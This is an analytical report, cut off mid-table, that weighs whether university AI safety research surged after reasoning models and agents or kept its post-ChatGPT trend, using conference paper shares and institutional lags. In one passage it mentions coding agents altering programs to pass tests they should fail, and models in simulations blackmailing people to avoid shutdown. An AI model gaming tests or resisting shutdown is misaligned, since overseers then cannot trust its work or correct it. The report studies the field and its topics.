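# AI safety in universities from 2024 to 2026: a new spurt after reasoning models, or steady growth?

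## What is being measured, and what would count as a spurt

AI safety is research on preventing harm from capable AI systems, whether from misalignment (a system pursues goals its developers did not intend), misuse by people, or a loss of human oversight. The subject is about twenty years old, and for most of that time it was a small part of university research. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a history of the field that runs to mid-2026, begins with the Future of Humanity Institute, which opened at Oxford in 2005 under the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A few other university centres followed, including Stuart Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley in 2016. Charities, independent institutes and AI companies did much of the other work in the field.

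Between 2024 and 2026 universities opened AI safety centres, taught new courses, hired specialists and published many more papers on the subject. In the same years AI companies released reasoning models, which work through a long chain of steps before they answer, and AI agents, which use tools to carry out a series of actions with little human direction. Academic interest was already rising after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. The new systems may have added to it by worrying or interesting academics, but universities act slowly, and some of what opened in 2025 was probably proposed in 2023.

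### How a topic settles into a university

A research topic is institutionalized when it acquires lasting academic structures, such as posts, courses, centres and regular publication venues. It then has a budget and must be taught even after its original enthusiast has left, so it no longer depends on whoever cares about it. *Where did the new economic sociology come from* (2018), a study of how a different specialty grew, attributes the stability of academic disciplines to their degrees, departments, journals and professional associations. Within these stable disciplines, researchers compete and move to fields that look promising, and the specialties they leave shrink.

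Researchers can migrate to AI safety quickly because they need almost nobody's permission. A doctoral student can switch from image recognition to deceptive chatbots within a year if the supervisor agrees. A conference track for safety papers needs a few organisers to agree and then has to wait for the next annual meeting. A new course usually needs a committee's approval. A permanent post needs a dean who will commit a salary for decades, and a centre needs outside money, a director, rooms and usually several posts. In a spurt, the number of papers should therefore rise first and the number of centres last.

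The slow forms of growth, such as new chairs, are better evidence that a topic will stay. Researchers who moved into safety because it looked promising can leave just as fast, whereas a university finds it awkward to abolish a chair. Institutional commitments can still end, as when the Future of Humanity Institute closed in April 2024, during the supposed boom.

*Institutional Context and Growth of New Research Fields* (Jappe and Heinze, 2016) compares state universities in Germany and the United States, and treats renewal in science partly as a matter of gradual institutional change. If local institutions do influence growth in this way, the same event could affect an American department and a German one in different years.

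Funding adds a further delay of irregular length. *A genealogy of AI safety* compared grants with paper counts and found that they rarely rose together. Preprints on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, rose more than ninefold between 2021 and 2025 on only about $1 million of traceable grants. That figure excludes what companies spend on their own teams, so the true gap between growth in papers and funding is smaller. Evaluations, meaning tests of what models can do and how they behave, had no itemised grants before 2024 and then about $97 million, nearly all of it in 2024 and 2025. Someone with a laptop and a downloaded model can write a paper before a grant arrives, but a centre needs money before it can open.

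### The AI milestones

The events that universities might have reacted to are these:

- November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT, which brings language models to a mass public.
- March 2023: OpenAI releases GPT-4, a much more capable successor to the model behind ChatGPT.
- September 2024: OpenAI releases o1-preview, the first public reasoning model. In its system card for the o1 series, OpenAI (2024) describes using large-scale reinforcement learning (training by reward) to make the models produce a long chain of thought before they respond.
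- January 2025: the Chinese company DeepSeek releases DeepSeek-R1, the first reasoning model with open weights, which means that anyone can download it, inspect it and retrain it.
- 2025 and 2026: agents begin to do useful work, first in programming.

The last item has no single date. In *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks* (2025), Adam Gleave, who heads the safety nonprofit FAR.AI, dates the start of a "flurry" of coding agents to December 2024. He illustrates this with SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software engineering tasks. The early agent Devin solved about 14% of them in March 2024, Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed 50% in early 2025, and two models released that November reached 74%. Agents kept improving in 2026. In April, according to *A genealogy of AI safety*, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a 32-step network attack that the UK's AI Security Institute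 uses as a test.

Reasoning models made AI far more reliable on multi-step problems, and agents let it act on the results, so failures that researchers had mostly discussed in theory began to appear in working software.

### The two hypotheses

One hypothesis is that reasoning models and agents set off a new spurt, meaning that they caused academic AI safety to grow more than it would have on the earlier trend. The other is that the rise that began after ChatGPT continued, and that universities would have produced roughly as many safety papers, courses, posts and centres in 2025 and 2026 even if reasoning models and agents had arrived some years later.

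Both hypotheses allow for rapid growth after 2024, so growth alone cannot decide between them. The spurt hypothesis requires additional safety research, beyond what would have been done anyway. An increase in papers with "reasoning" or "agent" in the title is not enough to show this, because those papers may have come from researchers who would otherwise have written about chatbots.

*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) comes closest to a published case for the continued rise. It analyzes 69,290 papers that ten AI conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025, and places the inflection in safety's share of those papers between 2023 and 2024. It notes that this agrees with accounts that date the institutional rise of safety to 2023. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, which covers the three largest machine learning conferences, also describes the increase from 2023 to 2024 as especially fast.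 Reasoning models cannot explain that increase, because authors had submitted their papers for the 2024 conferences before OpenAI released o1-preview.

This is suggestive, but neither work was designed to test the question. Silva was investigating why safety research hardly mentions race, and spends only a sentence or two on the timing of the growth. Growth that sped up in 2024 could also have sped up again later. The evidence does establish that the field was already growing fast before reasoning models appeared, so anyone who credits them with a spurt would have to show that growth then rose above that already high rate.

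Gleave is loosely on the same side. At the end of 2025, Gleave told a workshop with more than 300 registered attendees that there had been "a real explosion of interest in alignment" since the first such workshop, held a few months after ChatGPT's release. Gleave described reasoning models and coding agents as the great changes of 2025 but did not attribute the growing interest to them. One speaker's impression of a growing audience is weak evidence, and the audience came from companies and nonprofits as well as universities.

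Nobody seems to have defended the spurt hypothesis in print, at least as a claim about universities. It is still a reasonable guess, and Gleave's survey of 2025 gives most of the reasons for it. Coding agents altered programs so that they would pass tests they should have failed. In simulated offices, models facing shutdown resorted to blackmail without being prompted to. These are good research problems, and they were new or newly easy to study. The open weights of DeepSeek-R1 may have mattered as much as its abilities, since a university group that could never afford to train such a model could now study its internals. If academics follow promising problems, one would expect some of them to have taken these up. It is harder to say how many of them were new to safety.

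The rise may also be older than ChatGPT, which would complicate both hypotheses. According to *Still a drop in the bucket*, by the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, research on AI safety grew by 312% between 2018 and 2023, or about 33% a year. Most of that period came before ChatGPT. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) found something similar among 49 organisations that work on policy, governance and advocacy and have 500 full-time staff in total. Its graphs show growth picking up around 2023, but a linear model fits the whole period from 2010 to 2025 well, at about 30% a year.

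Neither source isolates universities, so their rates cannot serve directly as a baseline here. They do show that the same history can easily be described as an acceleration in 2023, judging by the graph, or as steady growth with some fluctuation, if a line is fitted through fifteen years. The choice between the two hypotheses depends on whether later growth exceeded the trend in place by the autumn of 2024, and very little on what started the rise.

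### Share, factor and gain

Counting safety papers is a poor way to find that trend, because the number of AI papers of every kind has been growing fast. Maganur and Kejriwal (2026), in *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, collected preprints from the artificial intelligence category of arXiv, the public archive where most AI researchers post papers before or without peer review. They retrieved 12,520 papers for 2021, 14,805 for 2022, 21,847 for 2023, 33,061 for 2024 and 44,832 for 2025. A topic that stayed at 5% of that category would still have grown by 36% in the last year, from about 1,650 papers in 2024 to about 2,240 in 2025.

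The share of papers on a subject is a better measure than the count of whether AI researchers are turning towards it. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), uses keywords to track papers on "responsible AI", a label broader than AI safety that also covers fairness, privacy, transparency and explainability. The number of these papers at six conferences rose 19%, from 1,278 in 2024 to 1,521 in 2025. But at the four general conferences among the six, they made up roughly 8% of accepted papers in 2025, a share that Stanford HAI describes as flat since 2019.

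The safety share is therefore the number of safety papers divided by the number of all papers in the same venue or archive and the same period. If $n_t$ is the number of safety papers in year $t$ and $N_t$ the number of all papers, the share is

$$s_t = \frac{n_t}{N_t}.$$

The measured share of safety research depends on what a classifier counts as safety, and datasets differ on that, so only shares from the same dataset are comparable from year to year.

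There are two natural ways to describe how a share changes. The growth factor is this year's value divided by last year's, $s_t / s_{t-1}$. The yearly gain is this year's share minus last year's, $s_t - s_{t-1}$, in percentage points. They can give opposite impressions of the same data. Take an invented series in which safety's share runs 1%, 2%, 4%, 6%, 8%:

| Year | Safety share | Growth factor | Yearly gain |
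|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | – | – |
| 2 | 2% | 2.00 | 1 point |
| 3 | 4% | 2.00 | 2 points |
| 4 | 6% | 1.50 | 2 points |
| 5 | 8% | 1.33 | 2 points |

Since year 3, the growth factor has been falling while the gain has stayed constant. Someone could cite the factors in the middle column to argue that the boom is over, or the gains in the last column to argue that it continues, and the arithmetic would be correct in both cases.

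The factor is the more useful measure if safety researchers mainly recruit other safety researchers, by supervising students and writing papers that others follow up, because growth should then be roughly proportional to the size of the field. The gain is more useful if some outside pressure brings over a similar fraction of AI researchers every year. Probably both happen. The factor swings widely when the numbers are small (a topic that goes from two papers to six has tripled). It also has to fall eventually, since a share of 8% that kept doubling every year would pass 100% in four years, so a falling factor is weak evidence that interest has cooled.

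A spurt is growth faster than the earlier trend predicts, beginning no sooner than the response lag allows. The response lag is the time between an event and the first academic output that could be a reaction to it. Whether growth counts as a spurt depends heavily on which trend is projected. If the invented series ran for another year and the share reached 11%, it would look like a small spurt against a steady gain of two points, which predicts 10%. Continued growth by a factor of 1.33 predicts 10.7%, which would leave hardly anything to explain. The doubling of the early years predicts 16%, so the share would be well below that trend. A share of 14% would be much more persuasive evidence of a spurt because it is well above the first two predictions, but it would still be a single year's figure, and those are noisy.

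### How long a reaction takes

Growth already visible in the spring of 2024 fails the timing requirement because it cannot be a reaction to a model released that September. How long a reaction should take to appear depends on its form.

Preprints responding to a new model take months to appear. *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (2025) cites RealSafe-R1, a version of DeepSeek-R1 with additional safety training. The RealSafe-R1 paper appeared in April 2025, three months after DeepSeek released the original model, and an empirical study of how to make large reasoning models safer followed in May. Peer review adds further delay, and Maganur and Kejriwal observe that preprints often precede formal publication by months or years. Conferences have fixed deadlines and review quickly by academic standards, so up to a year is a fair allowance for the earliest reactions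 to be published there, though many papers will take longer.

Starting a course takes more steps. *AI Degrees on the Rise*, an article from the online education company DeepLearning.AI, lists them: a faculty member learns the topic, proposes a course, gets a curriculum committee's approval and perhaps changes the degree requirements. The article calls this pace "poorly matched" to that of AI but gives no figure. A single course seems likely to take up to a year, since most universities plan their teaching a term or two ahead. A lecturer who can use an existing special-topics slot may need only a few months. Whole degrees take far longer. Carnegie Mellon started the first US major in AI in 2018, only five US schools offered one in 2021, and there were 78 such majors in a count from April 2026.

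For faculty posts, the paperwork is more informative. In Oregon State University's *Academic Faculty Search Timeline variations*, the timeline starts after the dean has approved the position, and preparation then takes six to ten weeks before applications open. TCNJ's *Faculty Recruitment Cycle Approvals* (2025), from The College of New Jersey, assigns a season to each stage of a tenure-track search. The stages appear to take about a year and a half, from late autumn to the spring of the year after next, including campus interviews, the committee's report to the dean, the dean's recommendation to the provost and a negotiation over salary and start-up money. The new professor would then normally start in the autumn. Some universities are quicker, advertising one autumn for a start the next. But a department also has to agree that it wants a safety researcher, when some of its members want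 somebody else. A sensible range for the time from event to arrival is one to three years.

Centres are the least certain case. They need at least one senior person and usually new money, so they are unlikely to be faster than posts, and one to three years is again a reasonable estimate. *A genealogy of AI safety* contains a loose precedent. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, held a conference in Puerto Rico that helped to bring the funder Open Philanthropy into the field. CHAI opened at Berkeley in 2016, with $5.6 million from Open Philanthropy over two years. That is a lag of one to two years, but the dates alone cannot establish that the conference contributed to CHAI's opening. A university can also create a centre very quickly by renaming an existing group, though this may change very little.

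Applied to the two main events, these lags give the following windows for the first reactions:

| Form | Response lag | Reaction to ChatGPT (Nov 2022) | Reaction to o1-preview (Sept 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint | a few months | first half of 2023 | late 2024 to early 2025 |
| Conference paper | up to a year | by late 2023 | by autumn 2025 |
| Course | up to a year | by late 2023 | by autumn 2025 |
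| Post or centre | one to three years | late 2023 to late 2025 | autumn 2025 to autumn 2027 |

A centre that opened in the spring of 2025 therefore falls within the window for ChatGPT but before the one for o1-preview. It may be a late reaction to ChatGPT, even if people at the opening were talking about reasoning models. The windows overlap from the autumn of 2025, and the overlap is longer if we count from GPT-4, since three years from its release ended in March 2026. For a centre or post that opened during the overlap, the opening date can't show which release prompted it. Better evidence is when the funding was approved and the reasons given at the time.

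Slow forms also spread a single shock over several years. Suppose that thirty universities decided to found a safety centre because of ChatGPT, and no others did so because of later events. Some centres would open in 2023 and most in 2024 and 2025, so a chart of openings would show growth accelerating just as reasoning models arrived. Conversely, if the agents of 2025 did lead universities to invest in safety, many of the resulting professors will not arrive until 2027 or 2028, so a lack of extra posts by December 2026 is weak evidence against a spurt. Papers are quick enough to have shown an effect by now.

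## Safety papers at the three largest machine learning conferences

Machine learning researchers publish much of their best work at conferences. The three largest are the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in spring, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in July and the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) in December. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* describes the AI Safety Research Tracker, a public dataset that covers all 55,794 papers these conferences accepted from 2019 to 2026, except those at NeurIPS 2026. The dataset is suitable for studying trends because it applies the same definition of safety to the same conferences throughout.

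### Sorting the papers

A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, read the title and abstract of every paper and put it in one of four classes:

- AI safety, with the label "frontier & misalignment"
- truthfulness, reliability and explainability
- ethics and fairness
- general capabilities

It classified 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, as AI safety. Each was also assigned one of 17 subdomains, such as interpretability, and scored on a seven-point rubric for how centrally it addresses safety.

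*How much of ML research is about AI safety* says that the line between safety and the neighbouring classes is fuzzy. The tracker's team revised the prompt until the results seemed fair by their own criteria, and they published the model's reasoning for every paper so that others can check it. If the model consistently labels slightly too many papers as safety, the share will be too high in every year, but the growth rates will barely be affected. Changes in how authors describe their work are a bigger concern. If people who do ordinary robustness work have started presenting it as AI safety, the model will record growth in safety research even though only the wording has changed, because it uses only titles and abstracts.

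The tracker's paper totals, at least, are reliable. Silva independently collected accepted papers from the official proceedings and found the same total for the three conferences in 2020, 2022 and 2023, and one paper fewer in 2024. The tracker has 298 more papers than Silva in 2021 and 70 fewer in 2025, but using Silva's totals would change the safety share by less than 0.1 percentage points in either year.

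### The yearly figures

The first four columns below come from the tracker. The last two follow from its counts, using unrounded shares.

| Year | Accepted papers | Safety papers | Safety share | Growth factor | Yearly gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2,701 | 9 | 0.3% | – | – |
| 2020 | 3,669 | 26 | 0.7% | 2.1 | 0.4 |
| 2021 | 4,674 | 31 | 0.7% | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| 2022 | 4,998 | 48 | 1.0% | 1.4 | 0.3 |
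| 2023 | 6,619 | 101 | 1.5% | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| 2024 | 8,905 | 370 | 4.2% | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| 2025 | 12,249 | 744 | 6.1% | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 11,979 | 999 | 8.3% | 1.4 | 2.3 |

Safety papers' share of all accepted papers grew fastest in 2024, when it rose by a factor of about 2.7. The growth factor fell to about 1.5 in 2025 and about 1.4 in 2026. The number of safety papers doubled between 2024 and 2025, but the conferences also accepted 38% more papers of all kinds.

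The share of safety papers has grown almost linearly since 2023. It rose by well under one percentage point a year until 2023 and has risen by roughly two or more every year since. A straight line from the 2023 share to the 2026 share rises by 2.3 points a year. It passes through 3.8% in 2024, slightly below the actual 4.2%, and 6.1% in 2025, which matches the actual figure.

One could still read the last two gains, 1.9 and then 2.3 points, as the start of an acceleration. The change between them is

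$$(s_{2026} - s_{2025}) - (s_{2025} - s_{2024}) \approx 2.27 - 1.92 = 0.35 \text{ points}.$$

If we treat each year's accepted papers as a random sample, the standard error of a share is $\sqrt{s(1-s)/N}$, or about 0.2 to 0.25 points in these years. The change in the gain depends on three shares, so its standard error is about 0.5 points, larger than the change itself. The gain's drop from 2.6 to 1.9 points the year before is only about 1.4 standard errors, so it is also weak evidence of a slowdown. The jump in 2024 is far too big to be sampling noise.

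### Which papers could be a reaction

All the papers behind that jump predate reasoning models. NeurIPS was the last of the three 2024 conferences to close submissions, and its *Call For Papers* set a deadline of May 22, sixteen weeks before OpenAI released o1-preview on September 12. The other two conferences had also finished before that release. ICLR announced its 2024 paper awards on May 7, and ICML met in July.

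NeurIPS authors had until October 30 to submit final versions, so a few may have added a mention of o1-preview to their abstracts, but they had chosen their topics and done the research months earlier.

The timing is closer for the 2025 conferences. ICLR opened submissions on September 13, 2024, the day after o1-preview came out, and its deadline for full papers was October 1. *Conference dates*, a personal list of deadlines, gives ICML's deadline as January 30, 2025, ten days after DeepSeek released R1. CSPaper's *NeurIPS 2025 Submission Sprint Guide* gives NeurIPS's deadline as May 15, 2025, and NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026* gives the next year's as May 6, 2026. Entries in this table without a day follow the conferences' usual calendar.

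| Conference | Paper deadline | Time since o1-preview | Time since DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2024 | autumn 2023 | before release | before release |
| ICML 2024 | early 2024 | before release | before release |
| NeurIPS 2024 | May 22, 2024 | before release | before release |
| ICLR 2025 | October 1, 2024 | 19 days | before release |
| ICML 2025 | January 30, 2025 | 4½ months | 10 days |
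| NeurIPS 2025 | May 15, 2025 | 8 months | 4 months |
| ICLR 2026 | autumn 2025 | about a year | about 8 months |
| ICML 2026 | early 2026 | about 16 months | about a year |
| NeurIPS 2026 | May 6, 2026 | 20 months | 15 months |

Hardly anyone can plan, run and write up a study in 19 days, so ICLR 2025 effectively belongs with the earlier conferences. It accounts for about 30% of the papers in the 2025 row. ICML 2025 is the first conference that could include papers responding to o1-preview, and only from groups that worked quickly. NeurIPS 2025 is the first that could contain more than a handful of studies of DeepSeek-R1. Coding agents spread during 2025, too late for most of that year's deadlines. If reasoning models and agents did cause a spurt in conference papers, it should be clearest in the 2026 row.

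The release of ChatGPT offers a rough test of this timing. OpenAI released it on November 30, 2022, after the deadline for ICLR 2023 but before those for ICML and NeurIPS 2023. The safety share gained only 0.6 points in 2023, then 2.6 points at the 2024 conferences, whose deadlines fell about ten to eighteen months after the release. The deadlines for ICLR 2026 and ICML 2026, the two conferences in the 2026 row, fell within the same range after the release of o1-preview. The share gained 1.9 points in 2025 and 2.3 in 2026. If academics had reacted to reasoning models as they seem to have reacted to ChatGPT, the 2025 gain would have been small and the 2026 gain much larger.

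This comparison assumes that ChatGPT caused the jump in 2024, which fits the dates but is not proven. GPT-4, released in March 2023, may have mattered as much. Researchers could also have reacted faster to reasoning models than to ChatGPT, since by 2024 many more of them had the tools to study language models and were used to doing so. In that case, some of the reaction would already appear in the 2025 figures for ICML and NeurIPS, but the total gain for 2025 was the smallest of the last three.

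### Comparing 2025 and 2026 with the earlier trend

Here are four projections that someone could have made at the end of 2024, using only papers from before o1-preview:

| Projection from 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the 2024 gain (2.6 points a year) | 6.8% | 9.4% |
| Repeat the average gain since 2022 (1.6 points a year) | 5.8% | 7.3% |
| Repeat the 2024 growth factor (2.7 a year) | 11.3% | 30.8% |
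| Repeat the average growth factor since 2019 (1.66 a year) | 6.9% | 11.4% |
| Actual share | 6.1% | 8.3% |

Three of the four projections are too high for both years. The one that reaches 30.8% was never credible, but the other two are reasonable. Compared with those two, academic safety research grew a little more slowly than expected after reasoning models appeared.

Only a projection from the average gain since 2022 leaves room for a spurt. It falls short of the actual share by 0.3 points in 2025 and by 1.0 in 2026, and the gap grows at about the time a spurt after reasoning models would appear. I consider this weak evidence, because the average combines a gain of 0.6 points in 2023 with one of 2.6 in 2024. The projection therefore implies slower growth than in 2024, and the actual share exceeds it only because growth slowed less than that. A line fitted to all the years from 2019 to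 2024 would give an even lower share for 2026, but the actual share was already above that line in 2024.

A better objection to the steady-growth reading is that reasoning models and agents could have kept the share rising by two points a year without speeding up its growth. Research fashions often fade, and interest in the safety of chatbots might otherwise have levelled off in 2025. Yearly shares cannot rule this out, because they don't measure what would have happened without reasoning models. But this report's definition of a spurt does not include sustained growth.

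### The missing NeurIPS

The 2025 row covers ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, while the 2026 row covers only ICLR and ICML, so the gain of 2.3 points compares slightly different sets of conferences. NeurIPS has the latest deadline of the year, so if safety's share of papers is rising, it should be somewhat higher there than at the other two. In that case, the pooled 2025 figure overstates the share at ICLR and ICML, and the true gain at those two conferences is larger.

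An exact comparison needs safety counts for each conference, which the yearly table in *How much of ML research is about AI safety* does not give. It does describe the three shares as similar. Suppose that "similar" means within one percentage point. NeurIPS accepted 5,286 of the 2025 papers by Silva's count, which leaves 6,963 of the tracker's total for ICLR and ICML. Dividing the 744 safety papers accordingly gives these possibilities:

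| NeurIPS share in 2025, compared with the other two | ICLR and ICML in 2025 | ICLR and ICML in 2026 | Gain (points) | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One point higher | 5.6% | 8.3% | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| The same | 6.1% | 8.3% | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| One point lower | 6.5% | 8.3% | 1.8 | 1.3 |

With a steady rise of 2.3 points a year, NeurIPS would be about one point ahead just because its deadline is later. The top row is therefore the most natural guess, although conferences also differ in the kinds of papers they accept. The gain of 2.7 points in that row is about as large as the pooled gain in 2024, but its growth factor is still far below that year's factor of 2.7.

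NeurIPS 2026 accepted 7,896 main-track papers, according to *NeurIPS 2026*, Sokolov and Kogan's (2026) analysis for the cloud company Nebius. They counted papers on agents and several other topics, but not on safety. Adding these to the tracker's total would bring 2026 to 19,875 papers. For the full year to match the gain of 2024, about 730 of the NeurIPS papers, or 9.3%, would have to be about safety, which is quite possible. Matching the growth factor of 2024 would require an implausible share of about 29%.

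A topic's share of papers can change quickly between spring and winter. Sokolov and Kogan found that the share of abstracts mentioning coding agents more than doubled between ICLR in April and NeurIPS in December, though from a small base, while the share mentioning chain-of-thought fell by about 40%. Papers on AI agents overall were slightly rarer at NeurIPS, at 3.4% of the programme against about 4% at the other two conferences. If safety papers were also rarer at NeurIPS, their share for all of 2026 would be lower than the partial figure. NeurIPS could therefore make growth in 2026 slightly faster or slower than in 2025, but a second jump like that of 2024 would require a very unusual share of safety papers there.

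Safety's share of accepted papers could also have grown because reviewers became more favorable to safety papers, with no change in what researchers submitted. Overall acceptance rates were steady. Paper Copilot, which compiles conference statistics, puts the NeurIPS rate at 26.1% in 2023 and 25.7% in 2024, and NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports 24.5%, or 5,290 of 21,575 submissions. The conference grew because it received more submissions. These rates cover all topics, however, and safety papers could have done better than average. More favorable reviewing alone could hardly explain why their share nearly tripled in one year, since safety papers would have needed an acceptance rate of around 70%.

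### Who writes the safety papers

To see where the growth comes from, the tracker's team matched a list of safety organisations, fellowship programmes and funders against the first page and acknowledgments of each safety paper. A language model then checked each match. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* reports that 5 of the 9 safety papers in 2019 had a tie to one of these organisations or funders. In 2026 the figure was 150 of 954, or 16%. (The team could not retrieve the other 45 safety papers of that year.)

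Most of the growth came from people outside the established safety community. Papers without a verified tie to that community rose from 4 to 804. The community itself published thirty times as many papers as in 2019, but its share of the total fell by more than two thirds.

The decline seems to have been abrupt. Across all years, about 600 of some 2,300 papers had a tie. Before 2026 the share was about a third (roughly 450 of 1,330), and in 2026 it fell to about a sixth. That drop is steep enough to raise doubts about the method. A fixed list of organisations will miss new ones, and several may have appeared by 2026. The team also estimates that it missed around 10% of affiliations in general, but correcting for that would raise the 2026 share only from 16% to about 17%.

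This pattern and the nearly constant yearly gain both suggest that researchers moved steadily into safety from the rest of machine learning. If safety researchers had mostly trained their own successors, the community's share of the total should have fallen less.

The 804 papers from outside the safety community may include many from companies that were not on the list, and can leave out papers from university groups with outside grants, so they are not a count of university papers. The tracker credits Open Philanthropy in 120 papers, more than ten times as many as any other philanthropic funder, and some of its grants go to universities, as with CHAI at Berkeley. The list of organisations also includes Mila, an AI institute in Montreal with close ties to the city's universities.

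The rules for naming a paper's main organisation also make the counts harder to interpret. A company counts only if its own researchers led the work, but a fellowship counts even if it appears only in the acknowledgments. A doctoral student's paper can therefore be credited to MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with safety mentors. MATS leads by this measure with 48 papers, followed by Mila with 46 and Google DeepMind with 42. When every paper with at least one author from an organisation is counted, companies lead, with 107 papers for Google DeepMind, 74 for OpenAI and 51 for Anthropic. The team admits that its rules were lenient towards non-corporate groups and that this inflated Mila's count.

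None of these counts shows how many papers came from universities. ETO's separate, older dataset of safety articles suggests that the number is large. The biggest producers in that dataset are Google, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, with Tsinghua University in fifth place, and Carnegie Mellon leads among highly cited articles. Universities probably wrote a good part of the 804 papers, since academics write so much of machine learning research in general, but the tracker can't show how much they wrote or whether their share has grown.

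### What the papers are about

If reasoning models and agents had drawn many academics into safety, one might expect to find them in the subfields that concern systems which plan, act and hide things. The tracker has few papers there. These are its totals for all years:

| Subdomain | Papers | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | what goes on inside a model |
| Alignment training | 457 | training models to behave as people intend |
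| Adversarial robustness | 298 | resisting inputs designed to cause errors |
| Red-teaming | 286 | attacking a model to find its weaknesses |
| Safeguards | 199 | filters and other protections against misuse |
| Scalable oversight | 164 | supervising work that people cannot easily check |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 55 | testing for abilities that could do serious harm |
| Monitoring | 53 | watching models in use for bad behaviour |
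| Multi-agent safety | 45 | risks from several AI systems interacting |
| Scheming and deception | 34 | models that mislead people or hide their aims |
| Agent foundations | 27 | mathematical theory of goal-directed systems |
| Policy and governance | 26 | rules and institutions for AI |
| Control | 9 | staying safe even if a model works against its users |
| Strategy and forecasting | 8 | predicting and planning for AI progress |
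| Model organisms | 5 | models with a deliberate flaw, for study |
| Biorisk | 3 | help with biological weapons |
| AI welfare | 2 | the interests of AI systems themselves |

The four largest subfields make up 73% of the total. Dangerous-capability evaluations, monitoring, multi-agent safety, scheming and control seem closest to the worries that reasoning models and agents raised, and together they have 196 papers. Most of the growth came from other subfields. Even if all 196 papers had appeared in 2025 and 2026, removing them would lower the combined safety share for those two years only from 7.2% to 6.4%.

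The large categories could include a good deal of work on reasoning models that the labels do not show, since a paper on jailbreaking DeepSeek-R1 would probably count as red-teaming, and a study of its internal workings as interpretability. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* reports that newer areas such as scheming and monitoring grew from almost nothing, and that interpretability overtook adversarial robustness as the largest subfield in 2023, which was before reasoning models.

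The numbers for some urgent topics are low partly because of where researchers publish. The tracker covers only main-conference papers, so it leaves out workshops, preprints, reports and blog posts, where much safety research appears first or exclusively. It also leaves out the separate NeurIPS track for evaluations and datasets, where a new test of dangerous abilities would most naturally appear. Work on agents may well have grown faster in these places than in main-conference papers.

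Alignment training, by contrast, may include papers that few people would call safety research. Its best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses people's ratings of a model's answers to improve the model. *A genealogy of AI safety* argues that RLHF papers multiplied because the method "stopped being a safety topic and became standard practice". A paper that makes RLHF cheaper might count as alignment training even if it was only meant to make a chatbot more helpful. Some of the 2024 jump could therefore reflect a rush to improve a method used to train ChatGPT. Removing the whole subfield would lower safety's share of all 55,794 papers from 4.2% to 3.4%, although the effect on any single year could be larger.

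The seven-point rubric might separate some of these cases, but it measures how central safety is to a paper, and a paper with a low score may still be relevant to serious risks. The tracker's team considered adding a score for relevance to existential risk but decided against it because they found that language models judged this poorly and people sometimes judged it inconsistently.

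## How the answer changes with the definition of safety

The figures for the three largest machine learning conferences depend on one team's definition of safety. Other researchers define it differently, and their counts range from about 2,000 to more than 50,000 papers over roughly the same six years. The counts jump in 2024 under narrow definitions but hardly at all under broad ones. None of the counts that include 2025 shows a second jump that year.

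### A narrow definition at ten conferences

Silva's count, the most detailed of these, covers 69,290 main-track papers from four general AI and machine learning conferences (including the three largest), three on language processing and three on AI ethics. A paper counts as safety if it is about aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misalignment, misuse, loss of control or catastrophic risk. Most work on bias and privacy goes into a separate ethics class, and work on the robustness of ordinary models goes into a reliability class. Silva took this definition from AI companies' safety frameworks and the field's research agendas. It is narrower than the definition in the *International AI Safety Report*, which also covers malfunctions and systemic risks.

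In the first of two sorting stages, the language model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash used each paper's title and abstract to classify it as safety, ethics, reliability or general machine learning. It put borderline papers in safety or ethics, because the second stage could only remove papers. This produced 3,172 safety candidates. A related model with a much longer prompt then rated whether safety was a side note, a co-equal goal or the main goal of each candidate. Silva dropped the papers that treated safety as a side note, which left 2,182 safety papers.

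To check the labels, a model from a different family, Gemma 4, repeated both stages on samples of 400 and 454 papers. In the first stage the two models agreed on 98% of papers about whether to keep them. In the second they agreed on 85% about whether safety or ethics was central enough for a paper to stay. That is less impressive than it sounds, because most candidates pass this test, so even two careless judges would usually agree. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

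$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. Here kappa is only 0.46, which implies a chance agreement of about 72%. The models therefore achieved a little less than half of the possible improvement on chance. Silva calls this the study's weakest label but points out that kappa is harsh when one answer dominates. Gwet's AC1, a statistic less sensitive to this, is 0.79. One of the study's authors also reviewed the 34 disagreements on this label and sided with the original model in 29, although someone who helped to write the definitions is hardly an independent referee.

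The weak label affects the level of the safety share more than its growth. The agreement figures imply that Gemma passed about 90% of the candidates, against 77% for the original model. A more lenient test would raise the safety share towards its first-stage value, which Silva puts about 1.5 to 2 percentage points higher in every year (the six-year totals imply an average of 1.4). Adding 1.5 points to every year leaves the yearly gains unchanged but lowers the growth factor for 2024 from 2.7 to 1.8. A more serious limitation is that the checks pool all six years, so they cannot show whether the models' errors changed with the field's vocabulary.

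These are the results. The combined row follows from the six-year total, and the last two columns use unrounded shares.

| Year | Accepted papers | Safety papers | Safety share | Growth factor | Yearly gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6,946 | 34 | 0.5% | – | – |
| 2021 and 2022 | 16,935 | 126 | 0.7% | – | – |
| 2023 | 10,736 | 160 | 1.5% | – | – |
| 2024 | 14,513 | 580 | 4.0% | 2.7 | 2.5 |
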